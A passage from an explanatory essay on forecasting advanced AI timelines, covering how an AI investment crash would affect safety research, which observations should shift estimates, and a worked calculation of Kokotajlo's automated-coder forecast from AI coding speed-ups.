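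A delay helps safety research only if enough of the research continues. Suppose an important system is three years away and safety groups do one unit of work a year, so they would complete three units before it arrives. If a crash delays the system by two years but halves their output for all five years, they would complete only 2.5. To complete more than three, they would have to keep more than 60 per cent of their capacity. Extra time is more valuable for work that more money can't speed up, such as training specialists or negotiating a treaty, and less valuable for tests that require models nobody has built yet.

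A lull might not be worldwide either. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world if the American boom collapsed. American researchers might then have more time to study American models but less influence over the models people used.

### What should change a forecast

The table sorts common observations by how much they should move estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

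| Observation | Effect on timelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The length of tasks that AI can complete grows much faster or slower for a year | Large | It measures ability directly |
| AI speeds up software engineers by much more or less than expected | Large | It measures both usefulness and the help AI gives to AI research |
| Leading developers cut spending on training and experiments | Large if the cut lasts | Both bigger models and better methods depend on it |
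| AI companies' revenue falls behind expectations | Moderate | It reflects usefulness, but also prices and competition |
| AI shares crash | Small unless spending follows | Interest rates and profits affect prices too |
| One new model disappoints | Small | The next one may use a different method |
| Newspapers turn hostile | Very small | Reporters often follow share prices and each other |
| The number of AI papers falls | Very small | Companies publish little, and conference dates affect short-term counts |

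A better experiment on how much AI speeds up coding could move Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder by a year or more. His median estimate is that AI currently makes engineers at leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He assumes that the gain, the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling takes ten months, the total is 42 months. If the current speed-up is only 1.2 times, the top of the range in a study by the evaluation group METR, the total is 33 months even with five-month doublings. METR thinks its study underestimated the speed-up, while employees' own estimates are probably too high.

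Changes in spending need careful interpretation because they affect AI progress after a delay. Todd notes that past investment has already secured much of the coming growth in computing power, so a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to slow progress. A cut in training and research budgets would have an effect sooner. A forecaster who waited for worse models before reacting to either cut would be late, but one who reacted to the fall in Nvidia's share price in 2022 would have expected slower progress shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4.

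It also helps to decide in advance what would count as being wrong. For example, a researcher might write down that a year in which the time horizon doubled every 14 months instead of every seven would add two years to the median. That leaves less room for either of the excuses the EA post describes. *AI 2027* compares its scenario with events at intervals, and in 2026 it judged that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. This was a self-assessment on self-chosen measures, so a grade from someone who disagreed with the scenario would be more convincing.
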